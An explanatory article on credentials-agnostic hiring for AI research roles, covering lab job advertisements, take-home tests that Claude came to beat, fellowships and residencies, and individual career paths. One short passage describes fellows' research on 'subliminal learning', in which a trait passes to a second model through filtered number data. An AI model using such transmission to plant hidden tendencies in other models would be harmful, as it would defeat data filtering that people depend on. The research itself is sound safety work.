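# Research jobs at AI labs without a PhD or a machine-learning background

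## What the labs say about degrees and experience

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and smaller organisations that test and study those systems, employ people to do research in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. A doctorate used to be the usual way into this research, but several of these employers now tell applicants that they don't require one. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their approach is credentials-agnostic hiring, which means they choose staff by what applicants can show they can do and require neither a degree nor previous work in the field.

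The policy matters to people who want to do safety research, the technical work of making AI systems behave as intended and finding out when they do not. A programmer or physicist moving into it has to decide whether to spend several years on a doctorate first, and the employers' written statements are the natural place to start.

### Research scientists and research engineers

A research scientist chooses research questions and leads work on them. A research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments that the research depends on. If a scientist thinks of a change to the design of a language model, an engineer typically writes the code, gets the new model to train across dozens of processors without crashing, and tests it on suitable data, though the same person may do both jobs.

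In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguished research scientists from research engineers in much the same way. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and are responsible for the evidence through to the written report, while engineers build the tools and infrastructure that make the research possible and fast. The institute wanted people anywhere between the two roles. Applicants indicated which role they leaned towards, and one pay scale covered both.

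Research scientist and research engineer jobs differ more in the degrees they require than in the work they involve. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) compared public job descriptions and companies' accounts of how they organise their staff. A research scientist typically needs an advanced degree, usually a PhD, and a strong record of papers at leading conferences. A research engineer typically does not need a PhD, and industry experience or a master's degree can be enough.

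It makes sense that the PhD became the normal qualification for the scientist's post. A doctorate is several years of supervised practice at choosing an open question, working on it and publishing the answer, which is close to what the job involves. It also produces papers that an employer can read before meeting the applicant. An interviewer can find out in an afternoon whether someone writes good code, but it is much harder to test in an interview whether they can judge which questions are worth a year's work.

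At some labs, having a PhD also determined what work people were allowed to do. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, described this older arrangement in a June 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. At Google Brain, the Google research group that many of OpenAI's founders came from, people with PhDs were researchers, and software engineers handled data and implementation. McGrew thought this was bad for the research because researchers felt that writing data code was beneath their role, so they never came to understand the systems their ideas ran on.

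Large models have since weakened the division, because an idea that works only on a small scale is worth little, and making it work on a large scale is an engineering problem. Piskala argues that the two jobs now overlap so far that scientists and engineers can contribute equally to a paper, and that the main remaining difference may be rank, pay or theoretical background. Scientists may also do engineering work. One new research scientist at Meta, hired with a PhD, had essentially a software engineer's interview for a job that consisted mostly of writing backend code. But Piskala also notes that Microsoft Research still often requires its researchers to have a PhD and publications. The paper also relies largely on employers' descriptions of themselves. Its evidence about Anthropic, for instance, comes from Anthropic's careers material, so it can't be used to check that material independently.

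### One title for both

Some labs call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", a title Bell Telephone Laboratories gave its scientists in the middle of the last century. McGrew believes Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had the idea of using it there. Its purpose was to remove the distinction between engineers and researchers. McGrew added that this equal status proved useful later, when OpenAI had researchers without doctorates, including Alec Radford and Aditya Ramesh, who he says learned to do research at the company.

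Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, reported figures from Revelio Labs, which analyses job postings and LinkedIn profiles. The number of people in the United States with the job title has risen by almost 50 percent since 2023. At Anthropic, 33 percent of all staff hold it, compared with 30 percent at OpenAI and three quarters at the newer Thinking Machines Lab. Oracle and other older technology firms also use it, but they put "senior" or "principal" in front. The AI labs mostly leave such words out, so a former director and a former intern can have the same title.

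The shared title mainly matters after someone is hired. Colleagues cannot tell from it who has a doctorate, and an engineer who starts to lead research does not have to formally change jobs. Revelio's analyst Caelan Wilkie-Rogers told Dunham that, as far as he understood from people who work there, Anthropic still has internal levels and pay bands. Applicants also cannot tell from the title how the employer chose the people who hold it, so an advertisement for a "member of technical staff" may come from a team that wants a PhD or from one that does not.

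### Anthropic's careers page, July 2025 and November 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed statement of the policy, and has since reworded it. On 3 July 2025, Anthropic explicitly told applicants on its careers page, then titled *Join the team making AI safe*, that it required neither a PhD nor previous work in machine learning. By 30 November 2026, the page was titled *Shape how AI meets the world* and no longer included that sentence. The new wording was in place by 1 January 2026.

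| Subject | July 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "We do not require PhDs or previous ML experience" | No such sentence; "We care about what you can do, not where you learned to do it" |
| Technical staff with a PhD | About half | About half |
| Earlier ML experience | About half of technical staff had some | About half had none |
| Colleagues who never went to college | "Several" | "Plenty" |
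| ML experience for particular roles | Expected for some; applicants in doubt should ask the recruiter | No statement |
| What to put at the top of a résumé | Independent research, an insightful blog post, substantial open-source work | Much the same list |
| Advice to engineers | Apply as an engineer | Apply as an engineer |
| Job title | One title for all research and engineering hires | No statement |

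The newer page gives the same figures as the older one, since "about half had prior experience" and "about half had no prior experience" describe the same split. The advice on résumés is also nearly the same. But the newer page drops an explicit promise about requirements, along with the warning that some roles do call for machine-learning experience. Readers now have to infer the policy from a general sentence about ability and from the shares, which cover technical staff as a whole and not researchers or recent recruits specifically. They can reasonably infer at least that Anthropic does not require a PhD for every technical post, because about half of its technical staff don't have one.

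Even the 2025 sentence doesn't guarantee anything about a particular vacancy. It appeared on the same page as a remark that some roles expect machine-learning experience, and individual advertisements can have their own minimum requirements. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic asked for at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, the usual phrase for accepting work or self-study in place of a degree.

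In both versions, Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, even if they are drawn to research. It explained this more fully in 2025, saying that its candidates fell into two clusters, people with a lot of engineering experience and people with a lot of research experience, with few in between, and that it had built its interviews around that. An engineer will therefore do much better in the engineer's interview than in the researcher's.

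Anthropic also argues that the engineer gives nothing up by doing so. It says that its engineers do a lot of research, its researchers do a lot of engineering, and an engineer has as much influence on the company's direction as anyone else. As evidence, it says that all of its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, a position that in machine learning usually goes to whoever did most of the work. Anthropic repeated the claim about authorship in 2026. However, every paper could have an engineer as an author even if most engineers had never written one, and Anthropic does not state what share of its engineers have.

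In 2025, Anthropic still gave applicants different interviews depending on their backgrounds, though the division between research and engineering may have dissolved inside the company. A good programmer without a doctorate or publications could therefore take an interview that suited them. Someone with neither publications nor strong programming skills gets no help from this advice, because neither interview was designed for them. They may not find out why they failed, since Anthropic gives no feedback on résumés or interviews. It also asks unsuccessful applicants to wait 12 months before reapplying unless their experience or skills change materially.

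### OpenAI and the safety organisations

In its *Interview guide*, as of July 2026, OpenAI describes itself as "not credential-driven". It says it wants both people who are already experts in their fields and people who are "not yet specialized but show high potential", meaning they have already shown that they can get up to speed quickly in a new domain and produce results there.

That definition requires applicants to have already shown their potential at least once through something they did, so enthusiasm or raw intelligence would not be enough. People from outside the field can still meet it. A biologist who taught herself to program and then built a tool that her laboratory came to rely on would seem to qualify, even with no machine-learning experience. OpenAI's recommended reading also suggests that outsiders can qualify, since it includes a deep learning textbook and *Spinning Up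 in Deep RL*, OpenAI's own introduction to reinforcement learning, both of which a newcomer can work through alone.

At OpenAI, a recruiter reads the résumé and holds a first call before the candidate takes one or more skills-based assessments, which may be coding with an interviewer, a take-home project or a technical test. Four to six hours of final interviews follow. Candidates can therefore show their ability, but only after the résumé review, and OpenAI does not explain how its reviewers weigh a degree, or the lack of one, at that stage. It does advise candidates to be ready to discuss their academic experience as well as their work.

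Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes the clearest statement of any organisation that does only safety research. In *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo Research (2025) told applicants that autumn that it required no formal background or industry experience and welcomed the self-taught. But its list of requirements also included experience of empirical research on the kinds of problem Apollo studies, gained in a university, in industry or independently.

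METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, makes no general statement about degrees. In June 2026 METR (2026) was merging its separate openings for research engineers, research scientists and leaders of research streams into a single "Member of Technical Staff" post. It named no degree for the post and encouraged people to apply even if their background did not look like a perfect fit, but it described an experienced candidate who already knew how frontier machine-learning projects succeed and fail. By December 2026, METR's *Careers* listed a hiring process with a coding screen, take-home work tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for the tests and the trial.

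The AI Security Institute also relies on tests. In November 2026, its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* invited people "from a wide range of backgrounds", and the institute gave technical applicants one or two skills assessments. Its May advertisement named no degree but required a track record of relevant, high-quality work, which could include blog posts as well as technical publications.

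Redwood Research is stricter than Anthropic about earlier experience. In June 2026, it asked for experience with both machine learning and software engineering in all its technical roles, according to its *Careers* page. Small safety groups are therefore not necessarily easier to enter than large companies.

### Three claims that sound alike

The labs say only that they do not require a PhD. People who repeat this tend to turn it into "a PhD does not help", and sometimes into "you need no experience", neither of which the labs claim. Anthropic stated explicitly in 2025 that a PhD was not required and now only implies it, Apollo said so in its advertisement, and OpenAI's "not credential-driven" means much the same.

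None of the labs claims that a PhD makes no difference to an applicant's chances. An employer that no longer requires a doctorate can still value one, if only because it is a common way to gain the research record the employer asks for. In April 2026, FAR.AI, which works on AI alignment and security, said on its *Research Scientist* page that it was "excited by unconventional backgrounds", but it also listed a PhD or several years of research experience among the things a candidate might have. Someone without a PhD can qualify there, but gaining the experience listed as an alternative takes roughly as long as a doctorate.

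Anthropic's figure covers only machine-learning experience, so it may include people who arrived with ten years of software engineering or a career in physics. Anthropic also asks every applicant for direct evidence of ability. Apollo wants experiments, the AI Security Institute wants visible work, and OpenAI wants results in a new domain. METR's 2026 advertisement for a cloud infrastructure engineer named no degree but asked for at least eight years of professional work with cloud infrastructure.

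## What job advertisements and hiring tests ask for

Advertised job requirements vary a lot within one company, so someone who has no chance with one team may suit another very well.

### Three engineering jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic advertised *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* on 6 March 2026 for a safety research team that runs experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models. Its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advertisement, as of April 2026, was for the team that tries to work out how trained models function by examining their internal computations. Its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* advertisement, as of January 2026, was for the team that runs the first and largest stage of training for new models.

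| Post | Degree | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science, March 2026 | Bachelor's in a related field or equivalent experience; education credentials listed among things not needed | Significant software, ML or research engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with safety research |
| Interpretability, April 2026 | Bachelor's or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience | 5 to 10 or more years of building software; no research experience |
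| Pre-training, January 2026 | Master's or PhD under "Qualifications"; bachelor's or equivalent experience under "Education requirements" | A record of building complex systems; deep learning software; familiarity with large-scale ML |

The Pre-training advertisement lists a master's or PhD as its first qualification, but its education requirement is only a bachelor's degree. The bachelor's requirement is probably a minimum for the whole company, since it appears in the closing section on visas and office attendance, and Anthropic used exactly the same sentence in the Alignment Science advertisement. The master's or PhD is probably what this team hoped to find. Anthropic also told applicants that not every strong candidate would meet every qualification. So having only a bachelor's degree doesn't rule anyone out, but many of the other applicants will probably have the higher degree.

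For Alignment Science, the harder requirement for a newcomer was research experience. Anthropic wanted people who had already contributed to an empirical AI research project. This was a fairly modest requirement, since applicants did not need to have led the project, and Anthropic listed writing papers only as something strong candidates might also have done. But a good programmer who had never worked on such a project would not qualify, with or without a degree.

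Anthropic's Interpretability team didn't ask its engineers for research experience, because engineering had become its bottleneck. It needed people to keep training jobs running across thousands of chips and to build software that can change a model's internal activity as it produces an answer. Someone could have learned much of this at an ordinary technology company. A recent graduate who had spent a year studying interpretability would fall well short of the five years of software experience the team asked for. The team's advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, posted on 3 April 2026, called for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability, but set no minimum number of years in software.

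Anthropic has since reworded the Alignment Science advertisement. The new version, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted on 30 June, sets the minimum at a bachelor's degree or "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", and applicants can show that their field is relevant through professional work as well as courses. This makes the requirement clearer for someone like a history graduate who became a programmer. The research experience listed is the same as in March.

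Anthropic normally requires a PhD for some temporary posts. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post, a four-month fellowship open in October 2026 to philosophers, economists, lawyers and others, required a PhD, finished or in progress, or equivalent research experience. Anthropic wanted these fellows for their knowledge of their own subjects, which probably explains why it looked for academic training.

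### OpenAI's three routes to the same title

OpenAI uses the title "research scientist" for people at very different career stages. In November 2026, its general *Research Scientist* advertisement did not mention a degree. Applicants needed a record of new or improved ideas in machine learning, shown through "first author publications or projects". They also had to be able to choose important problems and carry out long projects on their own. These are demanding requirements, but because the advertisement says "or projects", someone who has published nothing could meet the first one by, for instance, inventing a better training method and releasing the code.

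In March 2026, OpenAI was also advertising a research scientist post for people who were doing, or had recently finished, a PhD in a technical field. The advertisement listed the PhD under "You might thrive in this role if you", so it may not have been a strict requirement.

OpenAI's advertisement *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), posted on 20 March, was for a small cohort made up mainly of undergraduates and recent graduates. They would join as full-time staff on $295,000 a year, spend a month in a research bootcamp and then move to a permanent team. The minimum qualifications included exceptional mathematical or algorithmic problem-solving, comfort with subjects such as linear algebra and probability, and evidence of learning fast without a teacher. The advertisement did not require a degree, a publication or machine-learning experience.

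OpenAI mostly wanted applicants to prove this ability through contests. It named the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, the Putnam (a mathematics competition for undergraduates) and the ICPC (a programming contest for university teams). It reasoned that many of its strongest researchers had first stood out in such competitions, and that exceptional reasoning ability is among the best predictors of success in frontier research. The first point is limited evidence that contests predict good research, because it leaves out medallists who became mediocre researchers and excellent researchers who never entered a contest.

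An olympiad medal is also a credential, though no university awards it. It is rarer than a PhD and has to be won young, whereas a programmer of 35 can still take a doctorate. OpenAI did offer other ways to qualify, including ambitious independent projects and good results in its own challenges.

### A PhD "or equivalent practical experience"

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, posted *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026) on 2 July for a team in London. The advertisement required at least a PhD in machine learning "or equivalent practical experience". Applicants also needed two years of implementing algorithms in research code, and research experience in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) that included contributions to peer-reviewed publications.

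Applicants have to meet all of these conditions, except that practical experience can replace the PhD. They still need publications, so the exception would help an engineer who has worked on a research team for several years and co-authored its papers, but not a self-taught applicant whose excellent results are unpublished.

An earlier version of the same advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, was still on DeepMind's own job board in June 2026. In that version the PhD was only "preferred", again with practical experience as the alternative. The July wording looks stricter, but the practical difference is small because DeepMind accepted equivalent experience and expected peer-reviewed papers both times. The change may come from Google's standard format, which lists minimum and preferred qualifications separately.

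Google DeepMind's advertisement *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026), posted on 12 June, required a bachelor's degree in a technical field or equivalent practical experience, along with five years of software development and some use of deep learning software. It did not require publications, but it listed a PhD first among its preferred qualifications.

### A hiring test on an imaginary chip

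An advertisement only influences who applies and who gets through the first reading of résumés. A lab that wants to hire on ability also has to measure it, and one way is a work-sample test, in which applicants do a task resembling the job. Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimisation team, described one in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026. His team makes programs run faster on the expensive chips that train and run AI models.

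In November 2023, Anthropic was buying many more of these chips and did not have enough engineers to make good use of them. Hume asked on Twitter for people to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the team could interview. He spent two weeks designing a four-hour take-home test that let candidates use their own tools and, unusually for Anthropic, AI assistance.

Hume built a simulator of an imaginary chip with features resembling those of Google's AI chips, and candidates wrote code for it. The chip can do many things at once if the programmer arranges the work properly. For example, a program can add eight pairs of numbers with a single instruction while another part of the chip fetches the next numbers from memory, which is faster than doing the eight additions one after another. The original version also had several processor cores that could share the work.

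Each candidate received a correct but very slow program and had to rewrite it to finish in fewer clock cycles, the basic steps in which a chip works. The program followed many paths through a branching tree of data, a task Hume chose because it did not look like deep learning. Most performance engineers had never worked on deep learning, and he thought people with good fundamentals could learn the specifics on the job. Someone who had spent years making video games run faster could therefore do well without knowing how a language model works.

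Over the next year and a half, about 1,000 people completed the test. It helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers, including most of the performance engineering team. Hume found it most useful for candidates whose résumés showed little experience. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and Anthropic felt confident hiring them because of their work on the test.

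This is good evidence that a work-sample test can find people whom résumé screening would miss, but weaker evidence that the scores predict job performance. Hume wrote that the test "proved predictive", but his example was one man, who scored far above everyone else in the first batch and soon after joining found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Anthropic also never saw how the people it rejected would have performed, and Hume did not report whether the higher scorers among those it hired did better work.

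The method would also be harder to use for research scientists. A simulator can check in seconds whether a performance engineer's program runs in fewer cycles, but a scientist's choice of research question can't be scored that way.

### Claude overtakes the applicants

The test stopped working because Anthropic's models became too good at it. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 on the test, and it beat almost every human within the four-hour limit.

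Hume repaired the test that time. The problem was too deep for anyone to explore fully in four hours, so he moved the starting point to where Opus 4 began to struggle. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, candidates had originally started from a slow program that took 147,734 cycles, and now started from one that took 18,532. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because finding a free four-hour slot had been delaying applications by weeks.

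The second version of the test lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most humans did, that the chip's memory could not go any faster. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed, and after two hours it had equalled the best human result, about 1,790 cycles. The person who held that record had also relied heavily on Claude.

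Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He didn't want to, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because the engineers use AI in their daily work. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat Claude by a clear margin. But people spent about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, and Hume expected that anyone trying to direct Claude would always be behind it, so the best strategy might have been to sit back and watch.

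Hume first tried a harder problem based on some of his own work at Anthropic, and Opus 4.5 solved that as well. Engineers have struggled with the same difficulty on many kinds of chip, so Claude had probably seen plenty of similar material in training. He then turned to much stranger puzzles, inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics, in which players have only a tiny and awkward set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and his colleagues confirmed that people new to the puzzles could outperform it.

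Hume regretted that the new test was less realistic. The old one was a small sample of the job's work, while the new one measures how people handle a problem unlike any they have seen. He reported that early scores on the new test matched the quality of candidates' past work. That is reassuring, but it can't show that the test will identify good candidates who have little past work to judge, and the old test was most valuable for those people.

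It is also unclear how long the puzzles will stay difficult for AI models, since Opus 4.5 is the only one Hume reported trying on them. Models have improved a lot on the original test, which Anthropic released to the public. Paradigm, an investment firm not connected with Anthropic, runs a leaderboard that includes some AI results for comparison. Paradigm reports in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* that the newer Claude Fable 5 finished at 999 cycles after a single four-hour attempt, against 1,363 for Opus 4.5 in its best run. These are single runs that others may not be able to repeat exactly, but the gap is large.

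More ordinary tests have the same problem. In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, wrote in *Hunger beats tenure* that he had stopped giving coding interviews. He said they used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams, but Claude is now better at them than the candidates, and his most effective engineers do well regardless of their skill at such exercises. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) noted that Rieseberg has led engineering on the Claude.ai and Claude Code desktop apps. His decision concerns product teams, and research teams at Anthropic may still interview differently.

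Rieseberg thinks the change is good for people early in their careers. He has seen fairly new engineers overtake more experienced colleagues who are probably better at coding, because AI has made it easier to build a working version of an idea. But Anthropic had already hired the engineers he was watching. Newcomers may well do better once they are inside a lab and still find it harder to get in, if hiring tests no longer reveal their ability.

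The skills that now matter most are slow to measure. Hume's engineers spend their time debugging difficult problems, designing systems and checking that Claude's code is correct, and he found these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. A lab can look at past work instead, which favours people who already have some. It can also pay for a longer trial, like METR's two days in person, but it can afford to do this for only a few applicants.

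### An open contest in machine learning

OpenAI has tried a test that is closer to research. Its Parameter Golf challenge ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026 and gave entrants ten minutes on eight powerful chips to train the best language model they could. The model and its training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that top performers might get job interviews and that OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers in June. OpenAI set no degree requirement for entrants, and a sponsor gave away $1 million in computing time so that people without a laboratory could take part.

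More than 1,000 people entered OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* calls the contest a useful way to find people with exceptional machine-learning taste and persistence, but gives no number of hires. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI agents, which made it easier for beginners to take part but harder to tell who deserved credit for what. Many entries were small changes to someone else's leading solution, and on some days OpenAI received so many entries that it needed its own AI system to sort them for human review.

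The most successful entrant was an AI agent called Aiden, which set seven of the 47 records that OpenAI accepted, while the best human set three, according to *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026). Jiang runs Weco, which built Aiden, but he also traced the agent's winning ideas and found that almost all of them came from other people. Aiden took them from research papers and other entrants, sometimes from a note explaining that someone had given up on an idea because it was too hard to implement. That person may have had the judgement that OpenAI looks for in a research scientist, but would not have appeared on the leaderboard for it.

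## Who has been hired this way

About half of Anthropic's technical staff have a PhD. This doesn't mean that applicants do equally well with or without one, because the share depends on who applied as well as on whom Anthropic chose.

### What the staff shares leave open

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with a PhD and 9,000 without one apply to a lab, and it hires 50 from each group. Half of the new staff have a PhD, but the lab hired 5 percent of the applicants with a PhD and about 0.6 percent of those without one. If 5,000 people from each group had applied, half of the new staff would still have a PhD, but applicants in both groups would have had a 1 percent chance of being hired.

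Even a ninefold gap wouldn't prove that the lab favoured the degree, because the applicants with PhDs might have had more research experience and many of the 9,000 might have applied on a whim. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes applicant numbers by qualification, so outsiders can't calculate the success rates.

Anthropic also doesn't say how much the half of its technical staff with PhDs overlaps with the half who had already worked in machine learning. In a technical staff of 100, the number who arrived with neither could range from 50, if the same people had both, to zero, if everyone without a PhD had machine-learning experience. The number is probably somewhere in between. In 2025 Anthropic counted "a PhD of some sort", which would include doctorates in subjects far from AI.

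Anthropic gave the same share of PhDs, about half, in November 2026 as in July 2025. If it counted again and had hired many people in between, about half of those recruits must have had PhDs too. But it may have kept the old figure when it rewrote the page.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

The labs say more about their entry programmes, the paid fellowships and residencies that bring newcomers into research for a few months. Anthropic planned its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, mainly mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. Fellows would work full time for six months from March 2025, mentored by an Anthropic researcher, and each was meant to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

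The programme is now much larger and lasts four months. Mentors propose projects, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. As of November 2026, Anthropic told applicants they needed no PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. More than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025. Over 65 percent had published work from the fellowship, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts had joined Anthropic full time to work on AI safety.

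The percentages were higher for the first cohort. Anthropic reported, when advertising the May and July 2026 rounds, that over 80 percent of those fellows had produced papers and over 40 percent had joined the company. In a cohort of the planned size, that would be only five to seven hires. If all 200 later fellows had finished, 35 percent would be about 70 people, though some were probably still in the programme. So the number of hires has grown a great deal even though the rate has fallen a little. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish.

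Some fellows have done substantial safety research. In one project, fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and when they trained a second model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. When a company trains one model on another's output, harmful tendencies can pass between them in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only if both models started from the same base model.

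The Fellows Program is therefore a route into Anthropic that requires no credentials. Anthropic says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields, but it does not say how many had a doctorate or were new to machine learning. Rumage (2026) writes in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that relevant work history and a strong technical background improve an applicant's chances, although Anthropic does not require previous experience.

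Immigration law may exclude more people than the lack of a degree does. Anthropic has said it can't sponsor visas for fellows, who need their own right to work full time in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

Anthropic does not publish the number of applicants for the fellowship either, but MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives figures for a comparable programme. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of that independent AI safety fellowship, and about 120 of them, or one in 18, received offers. The odds at Anthropic could be quite different.

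MATS also published the formula it used to score applicants for experimental research. Research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The formula did not include degrees, but MATS multiplied the research part by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the projects they wanted, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. If two applicants each scored 80 out of 100 on everything, the one with directly relevant experience would keep a total of 80, while the one from a distant field would drop to 64.

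Taking many safety courses does not seem to make up for this. MATS counted the kinds of AI safety activity each applicant had taken part in. That count would have correctly predicted which of two applicants a mentor would want about 52 or 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

### OpenAI's residency

OpenAI has run entry programmes for longer. Its Scholars and Fellows programmes both existed by 2018, and it merged them into a six-month residency that started in April 2022. When OpenAI announced the residency in 2021, it had made more than 20 full-time hires through these programmes over the previous three years, and they made up one in six of its technical staff. That was a large share, but it implies a technical staff of not much more than 120, far smaller than today's.

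OpenAI expected to take a little over 30 residents in 2024, and by August that year its research organisation alone had a couple of hundred people. Jackie Hehir, who ran the residency, gave these figures in an online session that OpenAI (2025) later posted. She described a "very high" rate of conversion to permanent jobs without giving a number. She also said that every resident who received a permanent offer had accepted it, but this doesn't show how many received one.

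Hehir set no formal education or work requirements for residents. She said the technical bar was as high as for permanent staff, but OpenAI tested residents on mathematics and coding instead of advanced machine learning, because the ordinary interviews would have favoured people already in the field. OpenAI had hired professional poker players, who turned out to be good at statistics. But Hehir was mostly looking for people with somewhat established research careers in subjects such as physics or neuroscience. For many of them, a PhD in their own subject would have been the normal way into such a career.

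OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025), an advertisement posted that December, invited applications from self-taught engineers, independent builders and early-stage founders, as well as scientists from other fields. Applicants still had to be extremely proficient programmers and very comfortable with linear algebra, statistics, probability and calculus.

| Terms in 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI residency |
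|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six months |
| Pay | Stipend of $3,850 a week | Salary of $18,300 a month, plus equity |
| Place | Berkeley, London, or remote within the US, UK or Canada | San Francisco |
| Subject | Safety research, with newer tracks in other areas | Any of OpenAI's research teams |
| Permanent jobs | Over 35 percent of past cohorts joined Anthropic | "Some" residents may be considered |

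The last row matters most to someone giving up a job to take part. In 2024 Hehir said that OpenAI ideally wanted residents to stay on. The 2026 advertisement said only that some might be considered for this, depending on their performance and business needs.

### Two engineers who left their PhDs

Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson are the best-documented examples of people who reached safety research without finishing a doctorate. Both said in the podcast interview *PhD or programming?* that they had started one (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

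Ziegler studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to a PhD in machine learning although he had almost no experience in the field. He took leave after two weeks, partly because he had so much to catch up on and partly because he had no safety research of his own that he thought would make a real difference.

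Ziegler then decided to become a research engineer. Olsson described his preparation in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), the 80,000 Hours guide she wrote to accompany the interview. Ziegler first asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what he should learn. On Amodei's advice, he and a housemate spent about six weeks full-time on deep reinforcement learning, which was central to OpenAI's research.

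They read 20 to 30 papers at about two hours each, for a total of no more than 60 hours. They put more effort into turning a handful of the algorithms into working programs, which was good practice for a research engineer's job. They tried each program first on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then on Atari games. When a program learned badly, they looked for bugs before adjusting its settings. They kept working on one algorithm until their version came close to OpenAI's.

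Ziegler received offers from OpenAI and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation in Berkeley, and chose OpenAI's safety team. The team was looking for ways to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what counts as success. It had taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by showing people two clips at a time and asking which was better, and a few hundred answers were enough. Ziegler was helping to extend this method to systems that use ordinary language.

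Olsson had also been at MIT, where she studied computer science together with brain and cognitive sciences. She spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University, found the work solitary and slow, and left with a master's degree. She expected to end up doing data science for a company she didn't care about. She knew Greg Brockman slightly from MIT and wrote to ask him whether OpenAI had any jobs. He told her it was hiring software engineers. She later moved to Google Brain, where she studied why image-recognition programs give the wrong answer after tiny changes to a picture.

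These two people got such jobs without completing a PhD, but their academic credentials may still have helped, since both had MIT degrees and had won places on PhD programmes. Each had also been in touch with a senior person at OpenAI before applying, though Olsson's guide encourages anyone to write to the team they want to join.

Wiblin contrasted Ziegler's six weeks with the four to seven years that a PhD might have taken. But Ziegler already had a computer science degree and years of programming experience. Olsson's guide recommends this route only to people who have a technical degree or comparable experience and could pass a software engineering interview at Google. After learning the basics of machine learning, they should expect at least 200 hours of practice, or five full-time weeks.

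2018 was also an unusually good time to apply. OpenAI's safety team had about six people and had just opened a position for a software engineer with no machine-learning experience.

### Newcomers to machine learning

Christine McLeavey spent a year studying machine learning alone through online courses before joining OpenAI's Scholars and Fellows programmes in 2018. McLeavey later built MuseNet, which generates music, and by 2021 was managing a research team. Jonathan Ward came through the same two programmes and was due to return in 2022 as a full-time researcher on the Alignment team, which does safety research. OpenAI described both cases very briefly while advertising its new residency and didn't mention what degrees they had.

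Hart Andrin, a resident in 2023, described his path in the OpenAI session. He had studied mathematics, with perhaps one or two college courses in AI, and then worked for several years at hedge funds, using statistics to predict the stock market. He prepared by writing programs, working through exercises such as those in *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, and advised others to spend more time on coding and less on theory. He became a research scientist on OpenAI's Frontiers team and did not mention any safety research of his own.

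Andrin was new to AI research, but he had worked on similar problems at the hedge funds, where he built large systems that learned from data to predict an outcome. He found the technical side of the move fairly easy for that reason. Someone coming from web development would probably have had much more to learn.

### No degree at all

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has no undergraduate degree. He won a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to work on their own projects instead of going to university. In the podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that the adults in his life had not supported his plans until he had $100,000 to carry them out. He thought being "validated by a third party" made unusual choices much easier. Olah went on to study what happens inside neural networks, the subject of *Chris Olah on what the hell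 is going on inside neural networks* and one of Anthropic's main areas of safety research.

The fellowship, like an olympiad medal, was a rare credential. Olah also helped found Anthropic, so his career is weak evidence of how the company treats a stranger who applies without a degree. The colleagues who never went to college would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not say who they are or what they do.

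All these people had entered the field by 2023. Most of the evidence about later recruits is about groups, such as Anthropic's fellows and the undergraduates who did well on its take-home test.

### The people who did not get in

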